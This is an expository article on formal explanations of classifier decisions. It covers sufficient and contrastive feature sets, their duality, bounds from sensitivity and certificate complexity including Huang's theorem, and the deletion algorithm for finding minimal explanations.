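# Short Explanations of Classifier Decisions: When They Exist and How Hard They Are to Find

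## Explaining one decision by naming features

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one of a fixed list of classes. A bank's loan model takes an applicant's income, age and debts and returns "approve" or "decline". A digit reader takes the pixels of an image and returns a number from 0 to 9. The separate pieces of the input, such as the income or each pixel, are its features. Many classifiers, especially neural networks, are too complicated for anyone to understand a decision by tracing the arithmetic. Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of other ways to explain decisions, for example to an applicant who asks why the model declined their loan.

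One way to explain a classifier's decision is to name a few features whose values guarantee it. For example, a model might decline every applicant with a particular income and debt, whatever their age, job and other answers on the form. Such an explanation covers a single decision, not the whole classifier. Because the guarantee is precise, we can study mathematically whether a short list of features exists for a given decision and how much computation it takes to find one.

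### The definitions, on a classifier with three features

Number the features from 1 to $m$, and let feature $i$ take its values from a set $D_i$. With $K$ as the set of classes, a classifier is a function

$$\kappa : D_1 \times \cdots \times D_m \to K.$$

An instance is a pair $(v, c)$, where $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ is an input and $c = \kappa(v)$ is the class it receives.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has three yes-or-no features and returns class 1 when $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ holds, that is, when the first two features are both 1 or the third is 1. It returns class 0 for the other three of the eight possible inputs: (0,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0). The instance to explain is (1,0,0).

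A **sufficient set** is a set $S$ of features that, fixed at the instance's values, guarantees the class whatever the other features are:

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

For (1,0,0), the set {2,3} is sufficient. With $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$, only the first feature can vary, and (0,0,0) and (1,0,0) both get class 0. The set {1,2} is not sufficient, because it leaves $x_3$ free and (1,0,1) gets class 1.

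A **minimal explanation** is a sufficient set from which no feature can go:

$$S \text{ is sufficient, and } S \setminus \{i\} \text{ is not, for every } i \in S.$$

A **smallest explanation** is a sufficient set with the fewest features of all:

$$|S| = \min\{\,|T| : T \text{ is sufficient}\,\}.$$

At (1,0,0), {2,3} is the only minimal explanation, so it is also the smallest. The input (1,1,1), which gets class 1, has two minimal explanations, {3} and {1,2}, but only {3} is smallest.

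The last definition turns the question round, from why the classifier returned this class to what would have to differ for it to return another. A **contrastive set** is a set $Y$ of features that can change, while all the others keep their values, in such a way that the class changes:

$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c.$$

For (1,0,0), changing feature 2 alone gives (1,1,0) and changing feature 3 alone gives (1,0,1), both of which have class 1. So {2} and {3} are both minimal contrastive sets. A set is contrastive if changing some or all of its features can change the class. The set {1,2} is therefore contrastive too, because changing only feature 2 gives (1,1,0), even though flipping both features gives (0,1,0), which still has class 0.

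| Set of features | Sufficient for (1,0,0)? | Contrastive for (1,0,0)? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no: (0,0,1) has class 1 | no |
| {1} | no: (1,1,0) has class 1 | no: (0,0,0) has class 0 |
| {2} | no: (1,0,1) has class 1 | yes: (1,1,0) |
| {3} | no: (1,1,0) has class 1 | yes: (1,0,1) |
| {1,2} | no: (1,0,1) has class 1 | yes: (1,1,0) |
| {1,3} | no: (1,1,0) has class 1 | yes: (1,0,1) |
| {2,3} | **yes** | yes: (1,1,0) |
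| {1,2,3} | **yes** | yes: (1,1,0) |

The minimal explanation {2,3} contains a feature from each of the minimal contrastive sets {2} and {3}. This is an instance of a general duality between minimal explanations and minimal contrastive sets.

### Why the question is one of size

The set of all features is always sufficient, because fixing every feature leaves only the instance itself. Removing features until no more can be removed without losing the guarantee of the same decision gives a minimal explanation, so every decision has one. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) proves this as its first proposition. But a sufficient set can be too large to be a useful explanation, as when a bank explains a rejection by reading the entire application form back to the applicant.

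Minimal explanations can be short or too long to be useful, and both kinds appeared in some of the first experiments. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) explained the decisions of neural networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, which are tiny by later standards. On a dataset with 14 features, some decisions had a minimal explanation of one feature and others needed all 14. On images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, the minimal explanations contained about 64% of the pixels on average, or roughly 500.

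Nobody can take in an explanation that names five hundred pixels, but it is harder to say how many features a person can take in. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) puts the limit at about nine, citing a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Miller's claim was about working memory, which holds around seven items at once, and an item can be a group of things remembered together. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the string CIAFBINSA, which has nine letters but is only three items to a reader who recognizes CIA, FBI and NSA. The limit of nine is therefore a rule of thumb from memory research, and a specialist who sees several measurements as one familiar pattern can presumably handle more features.

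Experiments with people support short explanations, though less strongly than the theory papers that cite them tend to suggest. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) tested people on sets of if-then rules of varying length. It reports that every added kind of complexity slowed them down, extra lines most of all, and that satisfaction fell as complexity rose, but accuracy hardly changed. Lage and colleagues ran similar experiments with rules about the diets and medicines of invented aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In these experiments, newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, which suggests that a raw count of terms is a poor measure of difficulty.

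People do not always prefer the shortest explanation. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) studied explanations that use visible concepts to explain image classifiers. When offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 and 6% chose 64, so at most 12% chose 4. Participants may have overestimated how many concepts they could handle, since with more concepts they took longer and became worse at recognising them.

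The most recent evidence gives the least support for equating short explanations with good ones. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 explanations of the form "the class would have been different if these features had changed". They compared the ratings with seven standard quality scores, including sparsity, the number of changed features. Correlations with the ratings were generally weak and varied from dataset to dataset. This makes it hard to treat the number of features as a stand-in for quality. It does not show that length is irrelevant, because the study had the statistical power to detect only large effects and its explanations are closer to contrastive sets than to sufficient ones. The defensible claim is only that an explanation of several hundred features is useless, one of a handful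 is usable, and the usefulness of those in between depends on the features and the reader.

### Where the definitions came from, and their many names

Logicians had studied prime implicants, the minimal conditions that force a true-or-false formula to be true, for decades before anyone used them to explain machine learning. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) dates the start of formal XAI to 2018 and 2019 and credits two papers.

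The earlier one is by Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Their method converts a certain kind of probabilistic classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart-like graph that gives the same answer on every input, and extracts the explanations from the diagram. Their running example is a university that admits applicants based on four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed, and good grades. An applicant with "yes" on all four is admitted, and the decision has three minimal explanations: work experience and good grades; work experience, first application and passing the exam; and first application, passing the exam and good grades. A first-time applicant with work experience but a failed exam and poor grades is rejected, and the only minimal explanation is the failed exam together with the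 poor grades.

At the AAAI conference in January 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva presented a method based on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the classifier's output and the hypotheses are the feature values. They write the classifier as logical or numerical constraints and use a solver, a general-purpose program that determines whether constraints can hold together, to check whether some chosen feature values force the class. The diagrams of Shih and colleagues can grow exponentially with the number of features, and their conversion was specific to one family of classifiers. The solver approach needs no diagram and works for any model that can be written as constraints. Much of the later work on fast algorithms comes from Marques-Silva and co-authors.

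Both papers explain why a classifier labelled the same US congressman a Republican based on 16 recorded votes. The smallest explanations from the 2018 Bayesian classifier contain nine votes, while four neural networks trained separately on the same data gave minimal explanations of three to five. Ignatiev and colleagues count this in favour of their approach, but the comparison is between classifiers more than between methods, because how short an explanation can be depends on the function that training produced.

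Since the two groups worked from different traditions, the same object has several names.

| Plain name | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Sufficient set | weak abductive explanation (weak AXp); certificate; in some papers, sufficient reason |
| Minimal explanation | abductive explanation (AXp); prime implicant explanation (PI-explanation); sufficient reason |
| Smallest explanation | cardinality-minimal explanation; minimum sufficient reason |
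| Minimal contrastive set | contrastive explanation (CXp); necessary reason |

The term "PI-explanation" comes from Shih and colleagues, and Darwiche and Hirth renamed it "sufficient reason". Theoretical computer scientists, who had already been measuring the size of such sets for reasons unrelated to machine learning, call them "certificates". "Contrastive explanation", in this formal sense, goes back to *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* by Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020).

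Some of these terms are easy to confuse. Darwiche and Hirth require a sufficient reason to be minimal, whereas Subercaseaux and colleagues use the term for any sufficient set. "Necessary reason" changed its meaning within two years. Darwiche and Hirth used it for the sufficient reason of a decision that has only one, while Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use it for what others call a contrastive explanation. A prime implicant also differs slightly from a minimal explanation. As *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) points out, being a prime implicant is a property of the classifier as a whole, while an explanation must also be true of the instance. In the three-feature example, class 0 has two prime implicants, "$x_1 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$" and "$x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$". Only the second is true of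 (1,0,0), because $x_1$ is 1 there.

### Guarantees, as against heuristics

The Marques-Silva line of work aimed to replace already popular methods that came without guarantees. LIME perturbs the input, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. Anchors looks for a set of features that keeps the class the same with high probability. Shih and colleagues describe Anchors as a probabilistic extension of their own definition. Both methods treat the classifier as a black box and rely on sampling.

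Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, illustrate the danger with an invented example. A bank tells Clive that it declined his loan because he is between 30 and 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000, but it gave his friend Bessie exactly the same reasons for approving hers. They report that explanations that fit opposite decisions in this way turned up with a frequency of up to 99.7% for some datasets and models, though that is the worst figure and not a typical one. A sufficient set of features rules this out, because if the named values guarantee "decline", every applicant who shares them is declined.

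SHAP, probably the most widely used tool in explainable AI, scores each feature's contribution to the output instead of selecting a set of features. These scores can conflict sharply with sufficient sets. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a small decision tree in which the first feature alone guarantees the decision but has an exact SHAP score of 0, while the two irrelevant features score about 0.08 and −0.5.

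The guarantee requires a proof that covers every possible input and access to the inner workings of the model, whereas LIME needs only the model's outputs. In the 2018 experiments, the better of two kinds of solver took about 53 seconds on average to explain one handwritten digit, and the other explained none within an hour. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev concede that such early results "could hardly be considered encouraging".

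### What "hard to compute" means

Suppose a classifier has yes-or-no features and a proposed explanation leaves 40 of them free. Checking the guarantee by brute force means running the classifier on $2^{40}$ inputs, more than a trillion, and each further free feature doubles the work. A problem counts as efficiently solvable if some algorithm always finishes in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. **P** is the class of yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm. **NP** is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof might take far longer. **co-NP** is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. The sufficiency test, which asks whether a given set of features is sufficient, belongs to co-NP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, because a single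 input that agrees with the instance on the set but gets another class proves that the set is not sufficient. There may be no comparably short proof that a set is sufficient. A problem is **NP-hard** if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Computer scientists widely expect that no such algorithm exists, which is why hardness theorems come with the condition "unless P = NP".

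NP-hardness describes the worst case. Marques-Silva, whose earlier research was on solvers, complains that people in machine learning often take it to mean that a problem is hopeless in practice. He points to the simplex method for linear optimisation, which can take exponential time but rarely does. Modern solvers also solve many large instances of NP-hard problems. A hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast on every classifier of a given type, but it doesn't establish how long the search takes on the particular classifier a bank has trained.

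## When short explanations exist and when they cannot

The length of the shortest explanation for a decision depends only on the instance and on the function $\kappa$ that the classifier computes. A decision tree and a neural network that agree on every input therefore have the same explanations, although finding them may be easy for the tree and hard for the network. Most of the theory concerns two classes, "yes" and "no", and features that are 0 or 1, so $n$ features give $2^n$ possible inputs.

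The **certificate complexity** of an instance, $C(\kappa, v)$, is the size of its smallest explanation. Complexity theorists usually report the worst case, $C(\kappa)$, the largest $C(\kappa, v)$ over all inputs $v$. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, instead use the average over random inputs. They also point out how misleading an arbitrary minimal explanation can be, since the same input with $d$ features can have one of size 1 and another of size $d-1$. For example, this happens when the input is all 1s and the classifier returns "yes" if the last feature is 1 or all the others are.

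Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026), in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, describe a certificate geometrically, as a subcube of the input space on which the function is constant. Fixing $k$ features leaves a subcube with a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs, and all of them must get the same class. A class that covers only a small fraction $p$ of the inputs therefore has no explanation shorter than $\log_2(1/p)$ features. For nine features to be enough, the class must include at least one in 512 of all possible inputs. (The fraction is of combinations of feature values, not of the people who actually apply for loans.)

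### From one feature to all of them

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant passes all of $n$ checks, so the decision is a conjunction. One failed check explains a rejection, but explaining an approval takes all $n$, because any check left out might have failed. With 20 checks, the worst case is therefore 20 features. The average smallest explanation over random inputs has only 1.00002 features, by a formula in *A study of distributional complexity measures for Boolean functions* (Köhler-Schindler and Steif, 2024), because only about one input in a million is approved.

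If a classifier outputs the majority value of 101 binary features, fixing any 51 features that match the output guarantees it. Fixing only 50 leaves 51 free, and the output changes if those all take the other value. So the shortest explanation of every decision has exactly 51 features, whether the split was 51 to 50 or unanimous.

Giving one feature far more weight than the rest does not necessarily make explanations short. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 features in which the first has weight 1,000 and each of the others has weight 1. It returns "yes" when the weights of the features that are 1 add up to at least 1,250. When all features are 1, the smallest explanation contains the first feature and 250 others.

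The parity function returns "yes" if the number of 1s in the input is odd. Changing any single feature changes the class, so every explanation must include all $n$ features.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a class. The feature values on that path guarantee the decision, so any decision by a tree of depth $d$ can be explained with at most $d$ features, and sometimes fewer because some features on the path can be redundant. A tree of depth 10 can test up to 1,023 different features across all its branches, but each decision can still be explained with at most ten of them.

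However, explanations cannot all stay below a fixed length as the number of relevant features grows. Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov (2010) report a theorem of Simon in their survey *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture*. It implies that if a function depends on all $n$ features, explaining some decision requires roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ of them. With the exact constants, such a decision needs at least four features for $n = 1{,}000$ and nine for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$.

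### Explanations and contrastive sets

The example in the previous section, where the explanation {2,3} contained a feature from each of the contrastive sets {2} and {3}, follows a general rule:

> A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set.

To prove this, suppose first that $S$ shares no feature with some contrastive set $Y$. Then some input differs from the instance only on $Y$ and gets another class. This input agrees with the instance on all of $S$, so $S$ is not sufficient. Now suppose that $S$ is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with the instance on $S$ but gets another class. The features on which the two inputs differ form a contrastive set that shares no feature with $S$.

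A set that shares a member with every set in a collection is a **hitting set** of that collection. The minimal explanations are thus the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets. Likewise, the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets, because a set $Y$ is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient, that is, when every sufficient set shares a member with $Y$. Ignatiev and colleagues credit this duality, as a result about explanations, to the 2020 paper that introduced formal contrastive explanations.

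The duality gives a simple way to prove that a decision has no short explanation. If no two of $k$ contrastive sets share a feature, an explanation must contain at least $k$ features, one from each set. For parity, and for the "yes" decision of a conjunction, each feature on its own is a contrastive set, so an explanation needs all $n$ features.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) gives a less obvious case, a classifier that returns "yes" if a string of bits contains three zeros in a row. Three features explain any "yes", however long the string. A "no" can need many more. A 300-bit string divides into 100 blocks of three, and setting any one block to zeros changes a "no" to a "yes", so the explanation must include at least one feature from each block, or at least 100 in total.

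Counting disjoint contrastive sets can also give far too low a bound. When all 101 voters agree, at least 51 votes must change to alter the result. Any two sets of 51 voters overlap, so the bound is only 1, although the shortest explanation has 51 votes. The full duality still gives the right answer, because a set that meets every group of 51 voters can leave out at most 50 of the 101.

### Almost every function is a bad case

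Imagine choosing the class of each of the $2^{1000}$ inputs with 1,000 features by a separate toss of a fair coin. Take any one input and leave six features free. The other 994 features are sufficient only if all 64 inputs in the resulting subcube have the same class. One of the 64 is the input itself, so 63 coin tosses must match it, which has probability $2^{-63}$. The expected number of ways to choose six free features successfully is

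$$\binom{1000}{6}\cdot 2^{-63} \approx \frac{1.37\times 10^{15}}{9.22\times 10^{18}} \approx 0.00015.$$

So the chance that at least one choice of six free features works is at most 0.015%. Leaving more than six free cannot help, because every six of them would also have to work. An explanation of this input therefore almost certainly needs at least 995 features. With five free features, about 3,800 choices work on average, so 995 will usually be enough.

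Choosing a more favorable input hardly changes this. Across the whole cube, the expected number of constant subcubes with 11 free features is about $2^{-974}$, so almost certainly no decision of the random function has an explanation with fewer than 990 features. *On the Complexity of Hazard-Free Formulas* (2024) uses the same observation, that a random function is unlikely to be constant on any large subcube, to study the size of logical circuits.

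Trained classifiers may still have short explanations. A model file of $b$ bits can describe at most $2^b$ different functions, while there are $2^{2^{1000}}$ functions of 1,000 features, so any model that fits on a computer belongs to a tiny and unusual minority. But a small file does not guarantee short explanations, since parity has none even though a program for it takes one line.

### Decisive single features

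A better guide than the size of the model is how easily its decisions change. A feature is **sensitive** at an input if changing that feature alone changes the class. The **sensitivity** $s(\kappa, v)$ is the number of sensitive features at $v$. The **block sensitivity** $bs(\kappa, v)$ is the largest number of contrastive sets at $v$ with no features in common. As before, leaving out $v$ means taking the largest value over all inputs. Each sensitive feature is a contrastive set by itself, so the disjoint-sets argument gives

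$$s(\kappa, v) \le bs(\kappa, v) \le C(\kappa, v).$$

Sensitivity, block sensitivity and certificate complexity can differ even in the worst case. Köhler-Schindler and Steif give an example, which goes back to Noam Nisan, of a function that returns "yes" when exactly half of the features, or one more than half, are 1. With 100 features, its worst-case sensitivity is 52, its block sensitivity 75 and its certificate complexity 99. An input with fifty 1s reaches the last two values. Turning off any one of the 1s changes the class, and so does turning on any two of the 0s. The fifty single 1s and 25 separate pairs of 0s therefore give $50 + 25 = 75$ disjoint sets. An explanation has to fix all fifty 1s and 49 of the fifty 0s, which is 99 features.

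Nisan proved in 1989 that the gap cannot be arbitrarily large:

$$C(\kappa, v) \le bs(\kappa, v)\cdot s(\kappa).$$

The proof uses only the duality. At the input $v$, pick as many disjoint contrastive sets as possible and shrink each until it is minimal. Their union is a sufficient set, because otherwise some contrastive set would be disjoint from all of them and could be added to the collection. Now take any one of these sets, $B$, and change the values of its features so that the class changes. Because $B$ is minimal, restoring any one of its features restores the original class, so every feature of $B$ is sensitive at the changed input. No input has more than $s(\kappa)$ sensitive features, so $B$ has at most $s(\kappa)$ features.

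That left open whether block sensitivity could be very large while sensitivity was small. Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured in 1992 that some fixed power of the sensitivity always bounds the block sensitivity. For 27 years the best known bounds were exponential. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved the conjecture in about two pages.

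The proof goes through the degree of $\kappa$. Every function of 0/1 features is a polynomial in which no feature appears squared, and $\deg(\kappa)$ is the number of features in its longest term. Huang proved that $\deg(\kappa) \le s(\kappa)^2$. Avishay Tal had shown in 2013, improving a bound of Nisan and Szegedy by a factor of two, that $bs(\kappa) \le \deg(\kappa)^2$. Together with Nisan's inequality this gives

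$$C(\kappa) \le bs(\kappa)\cdot s(\kappa) \le s(\kappa)^4\cdot s(\kappa) = s(\kappa)^5.$$

Huang's own step concerns the $n$-dimensional cube, whose corners are the inputs and whose edges join inputs that differ in one feature. Huang showed that any set of more than half the corners contains a corner with at least $\sqrt{n}$ neighbours in the set. Gotsman and Linial had explained in 1992 why this would be enough. If $\kappa$ has degree $n$, the highest possible, then it does not agree with parity on exactly half the inputs, so either the inputs where they agree or the inputs where they differ make up more than half the cube. Some input in the larger group has at least $\sqrt{n}$ neighbours in the same group. Parity changes along every edge, so $\kappa$ must change along the edges to those neighbours too, and the input has at least $\sqrt{n}$ sensitive features. If the degree is a smaller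 number $d$, the same argument applies to the $d$ features in one of the longest terms, with every other feature set to 0.

To prove the statement about the cube, Huang labelled each edge $+1$ or $-1$ so that the resulting $2^n \times 2^n$ matrix $A$ satisfies $A^2 = nI$. Half of its eigenvalues are $\sqrt{n}$ and half are $-\sqrt{n}$. By a standard theorem of Cauchy, any matrix formed by keeping only the rows and columns for more than half the corners still has an eigenvalue of at least $\sqrt{n}$. Its largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the largest number of neighbours that any kept corner has among the other kept corners.

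For 0/1 features, then, all decisions have short explanations exactly when no input has many sensitive features, if "short" means bounded by a fixed power of the largest number of sensitive features any input has. The smallest power that works is unknown, but it is between three and five. The lower bound comes from Pabbaraju (2026), who constructed functions whose certificate complexity grows as the cube of their sensitivity in *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour*.

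The older exponential bound is more useful for explanations short enough for a person to read. A theorem in *Sensitivity versus Certificate Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2015) implies that $C(\kappa) \le 2^{s(\kappa)-1}\,(s(\kappa) - \tfrac{1}{3})$ whenever the sensitivity is at least 2. This is smaller than $s(\kappa)^5$ up to a sensitivity of 17. If no input has more than three sensitive features, every decision has an explanation of at most ten features, whereas the fifth-power bound only guarantees at most 243. At a sensitivity of eight, the older bound is already 981, so it doesn't help for an image with only 784 black-and-white pixels.

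The relation is much tighter for some kinds of function, such as monotone functions, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never change the class from "yes" to "no". Nisan proved that the worst-case sensitivity, block sensitivity and certificate complexity of a monotone function are all equal. A minimal explanation of a "yes" contains only 1s, because a 0 would not help guarantee that class. If every other feature is set to 0, the class is still "yes", but changing any feature in the explanation to 0 now changes the class, so all of them are sensitive at this new input. The same argument works for "no" with 0s and 1s swapped.

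If a non-constant function depends only on how many of its $n$ features are 1, as majority and parity do, then explaining some decision requires more than half the features. This follows from Turán's 1984 proof, recounted in *On the distribution of sensitivities of symmetric Boolean functions* (2023), that such a function has sensitivity at least $(n+1)/2$.

Every decision of a classifier can have a short explanation only if a shallow decision tree computes the same function. If the explanations need at most $k$ features each, some tree of depth at most $k^2$ is enough, a result from the late 1980s that Hatami and colleagues credit to three separate papers. The proof relies on the fact that any explanation of a "yes" and any explanation of a "no" must require different values of some shared feature, since otherwise one input could satisfy both. The tree works in rounds, each time testing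 all the features in some explanation of a "yes" that is consistent with the answers so far. Each round therefore tests at least one new feature from every explanation of a "no" that is still possible. After $k$ rounds of at most $k$ tests, the class is known. With nine-feature explanations the tree has depth at most 81, although it might have far too many branches to write down.

### What the worst case leaves out

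A theorem about the worst input doesn't help a bank much when it has to explain one rejection. The lower bound $s(\kappa, v) \le C(\kappa, v)$ holds for each instance, but the upper bounds depend on the sensitivity of the whole function. In a unanimous vote of 101, no single feature is sensitive, yet an explanation must include 51 features. The features that account for this are sensitive only at other inputs, where the vote is close.

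The theorem does not hold for averages either. Köhler-Schindler and Steif show this with a function called Tribes, which divides the features into groups and returns "yes" if all the features in some group are 1. With 1,024 groups of ten features, the ten features of one group are enough to explain a "yes", but explaining a "no" takes a 0 from every group, or 1,024 features. About 37% of random inputs get a "no", so the average explanation is long even though very few features are sensitive at a typical input. The table lists this case with the earlier ones, using values computed from their formulas.

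| Function | Sensitive features: worst case | Sensitive features: average | Smallest explanation: worst case | Smallest explanation: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of 20 | 20 | 0.00004 | 20 | 1.00002 |
| Majority of 101 | 51 | about 8 | 51 | 51 |
| Parity of 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Tribes, 1,024 groups of 10 | 1,024 | about 7 | 1,024 | about 383 |

Testing a classifier on random inputs and finding that single changes rarely matter is therefore weak evidence that its decisions have short explanations.

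Real features often have more than two values. The duality, the disjoint-sets bound and Nisan's inequality still hold, because their proofs don't use the number of values. Huang's step weakens, because his statement about the cube has no direct analogue once features have three values. *Sensitivity and Hamming graphs* (Asensio, Filmus and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proves that $s(\kappa) \ge \sqrt{\deg(\kappa)/(m-1)}$ for features with $m$ values each. Here $s(\kappa)$ counts every change of value separately, so one feature can contribute more than once. For pixels with 256 shades of grey, the degree is divided by 255, and for a continuous feature such as income the bound disappears.

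The theorem also assumes that every combination of feature values is possible. Suppose instead that features come in pairs, and that in every possible input either all features are 0 or exactly one pair has both features set to 1 and the rest are 0. The all-0 input has class "no" and the others have class "yes". No two possible inputs differ in just one feature, so the sensitivity is zero everywhere. Explaining the "no" still requires one feature from each pair, or half of all the features.

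### What this implies for trained classifiers

Theory alone cannot determine which of these functions a trained classifier resembles. A shallow decision tree has short explanations by construction. A linear model that spreads its weight evenly over many features behaves like the majority function. The small neural networks tested in 2018 fell at both extremes.

Wäldchen and colleagues point out that changing a small region of an image is often enough to change its class, as in attacks with "adversarial patches". They conclude that a sufficient set for an image classifier has to cover large portions of the image, whatever the size of the object in it. The duality partly supports this, because an explanation must include at least one pixel from every region whose change can alter the class. Suppose changing any 4-by-4 square in a 28-by-28 image can alter the class. The image divides into 49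 such squares, so an explanation needs at least 49 pixels, spread over the whole image. But a regular grid of 49 pixels meets every 4-by-4 square, so patches of this size force only 6% of the pixels into an explanation. The minimal explanations measured in 2018 were about ten times that size, so something besides small patches must have made them so long.

Rare exceptions can also rule out short explanations. Blanc and colleagues observe that a single feature can guarantee a decision with 99% probability even when guaranteeing it with certainty takes all the features. For example, a classifier with 20 features could return the value of the first feature, except on the 19 inputs where the first feature is 1 and exactly one other feature is 0, where it returns 0. When the input is all 1s, changing any one feature changes the decision, so an exact explanation needs all 20. Yet of the 524,288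 inputs where the first feature is 1, only those 19 get class 0. A classifier can follow a very simple rule almost everywhere and still make a decision that has no short exact explanation, which is the main argument for accepting explanations that hold for most inputs.

Robustness to a few changes does little to guarantee a short explanation. If no change to $r$ or fewer features can alter a decision, then any $n - r$ features are sufficient, because the $r$ left out cannot alter it. If the decision on a 784-pixel image withstands any change to ten pixels, this guarantees only an explanation of 774 pixels. The guarantee is exact for the unanimous vote, whose decision withstands changes to any 50 of its 101 features and needs 51 features to explain.

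The theory does provide a quick way to show that a particular decision has no short explanation. Anyone who can run the classifier can change features one at a time and see which changes alter the class. Each feature that alters the class on its own belongs to every explanation of that decision. Contrastive sets among the other features raise the minimum length further if they do not overlap, and twenty such sets rule out a ten-feature explanation. Failing to find such sets does not prove that a short explanation exists, as the unanimous vote example shows. The only general way to show that one exists is to find it and prove that it is sufficient.

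## Finding a minimal explanation by removing features

A short algorithm finds a minimal explanation for any decision, provided we can test whether a set of features is sufficient. It starts with all the features and tries removing each one in turn.

1. Let $S$ be the set of all features, and put the features in some order.
2. Take the next feature $i$ and test whether $S \setminus \{i\}$ is sufficient.
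3. If it is, remove $i$ from $S$ for good. If it isn't, leave $i$ in $S$.
4. When every feature has had one turn, return $S$.

The three-feature classifier from the first section returns class 1 when $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ holds. Given the input (1,1,1), if the algorithm tries to remove features in the order 1, 2, 3, it removes features 1 and 2, because $x_3 = 1$ guarantees class 1 without them. It keeps feature 3, because with nothing fixed the class could be 0, so the result is {3}. If it tries the order 3, 1, 2, it removes feature 3 and has to keep the other two, so the result is {1,2}.

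This procedure is usually called the deletion algorithm. Ignatiev and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018, but it is much older. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) credits it to 1990 work by Selman and Levesque. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) traces it back at least to Leslie Valiant, and says some authors find it implicit in 19th-century work.

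### Why one pass is enough

The algorithm never needs to retry a feature it kept, even though the set has since shrunk, because adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. If $T$ contains a sufficient set $S$, every input that agrees with the instance on $T$ also agrees with it on $S$, and so gets the same class.

Let $S$ now be the set that the algorithm returns. It is sufficient, because the algorithm removes a feature only when the rest passes the test. Suppose that some feature $i$ in $S$ could still go, so that $S \setminus \{i\}$ is sufficient. When $i$ had its turn, the current set $C$ contained all of $S$, since the algorithm never puts a feature back. Then $C \setminus \{i\}$ contains $S \setminus \{i\}$ and was sufficient too, so the algorithm would have removed $i$, which it did not. Hence $S$ is minimal. (The argument breaks down for explanations that only have to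 hold with high probability, because there, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, fixing more features can lower the probability.)

For $n$ features, the algorithm runs $n$ sufficiency tests and does little other computation. It therefore finds a minimal explanation in polynomial time whenever the test takes polynomial time, as it does for linear models and decision trees.

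For other classifiers, running the test takes nearly all the time. Ignatiev and colleagues needed 53 seconds per handwritten digit, or about 0.07 seconds for each of 784 tests. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports search times on the order of hours for networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons, using a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false constraints. The researchers therefore also tried a solver that handles arithmetic directly.

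### How far minimal can be from smallest

The example from Blanc and colleagues in the previous section, where one input has minimal explanations of one feature and of all the others, shows how badly the deletion algorithm can do. With feature 1 as the decisive one, the classifier returns "yes" when

$$x_1 \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge \cdots \wedge x_n)$$

holds, and every feature of the input is 1. If the algorithm tries feature 1 first, it removes it and then has to keep all the others, so it returns $n-1$ features where one would do.

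In this example, the algorithm goes wrong only if it considers feature 1 first, which happens with probability $1/n$ in a random order. If any other feature comes first, the algorithm removes that feature, has to keep feature 1 when it gets there, and ends with {1}.

Random orders do much worse when there is one short explanation and a great many long ones. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 features returns "yes" if nine special features are all 1, or if at least 500 of the 991 ordinary features are. When every feature is 1, the nine special features are the smallest explanation. The algorithm finds them only if it tries to remove 492 ordinary features before any special one, which happens in about one random order in 460. Otherwise it returns 500 ordinary features.

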